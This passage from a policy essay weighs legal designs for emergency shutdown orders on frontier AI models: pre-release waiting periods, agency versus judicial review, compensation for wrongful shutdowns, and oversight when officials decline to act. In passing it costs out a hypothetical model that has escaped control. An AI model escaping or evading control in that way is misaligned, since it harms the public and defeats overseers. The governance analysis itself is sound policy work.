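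In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a position closer to the coalition's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A fixed wait is attractive because nobody has to find that a catastrophe is imminent, although someone would still have to decide which models are "much stronger". Axios reported that David Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would write rules for its own benefit. Sacks has a point about expensive testing, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones, but his objection is weaker against the wait, which would slow the leading companies most.

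Whoever decides will also need evidence that the developer may not want to share. The Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security demand documents and testimony, but a company doesn't have to preserve the model's records until an order is issued. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission because, in the chemical plant case, the best witness might be an engineer who thinks the developer is wrong to leave the model running.

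### False alarms and missed ones

In June 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration warned people not to eat certain tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak. The main source turned out to be peppers. Tomato growers lost more than $100 million, and a federal appeals court later held that the government didn't have to compensate them.

The Federal Aviation Administration made the opposite mistake. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States did the same two days later.

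The comparison isn't exact, but a wrongful AI shutdown would probably cost more than the tomato warning. At $20 million a day, a model's users and developer would lose $100 million in five days. Patients could also be harmed if a hospital had no backup for the model that checked its prescriptions. Neither House bill offers compensation. Paying companies whose models turned out to be safe would make companies more willing to report problems, but might make officials reluctant to order a shutdown.

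A rough calculation helps with the choice between an official and a judge. The danger from the escaped model in the section on imminence came to $411 million over a week, or about $59 million a day. Assume that only half of such alarms are genuine. The average cost per alarm of one day's delay, compared with one day's shutdown, is:

Leaving the model on while a judge reads the papers: 1/2 × $59 million ≈ $29 million

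Switching it off for the day: 1/2 × $20 million = $10 million

On these numbers the official should stop the model first. But a judge becomes very valuable after that. Suppose every suspension would otherwise last 45 days. If a judge looked at each case after one day and released half of the safe models, the average saving per alarm would be:

1/2 × 1/2 × 44 days × $20 million = $220 million

The judge would also make mistakes. Wrongly releasing one in ten of the dangerous models would add expected deaths valued at about $18 million over the rest of the week, far less than the saving. The result would change if a mistake could kill thousands of people, and nobody knows what share of AI alarms will be genuine.

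Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can start monitoring a suspected foreign agent without a court order in an emergency, but must apply to a special court within seven days. The FRONTIER Act could likewise make a provisional order lapse after a week unless a judge extended it. That seems better than waiting for a judge before acting, as in Anthropic's draft, or keeping judges out for up to 45 days.

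### When the official does nothing

If the trigger is met but no official acts, a judge can't intervene under any of these American proposals. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. So people who live near the chemical plant couldn't challenge the Secretary's refusal to order a shutdown, though a developer could challenge a wrongful one. Anthropic's draft has the same gap, because a judge would hear the case only if the Commerce Department brought it.

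The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, but only for "consideration". The Secretary must notify Congress after issuing an order but doesn't have to tell anyone after rejecting a referral. State attorneys general who sign up can receive referrals, so a rejection might not stay secret, but they can't issue the order themselves.

Congress could require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within 24 hours, with reasons, and send the answer to the committees that receive the orders. An official who rejected a warning would then have to sign a document that Congress could read while there was still time to object. The aviation agency's estimate of 15 more crashes, by contrast, became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019, nine months after the crash in Ethiopia.
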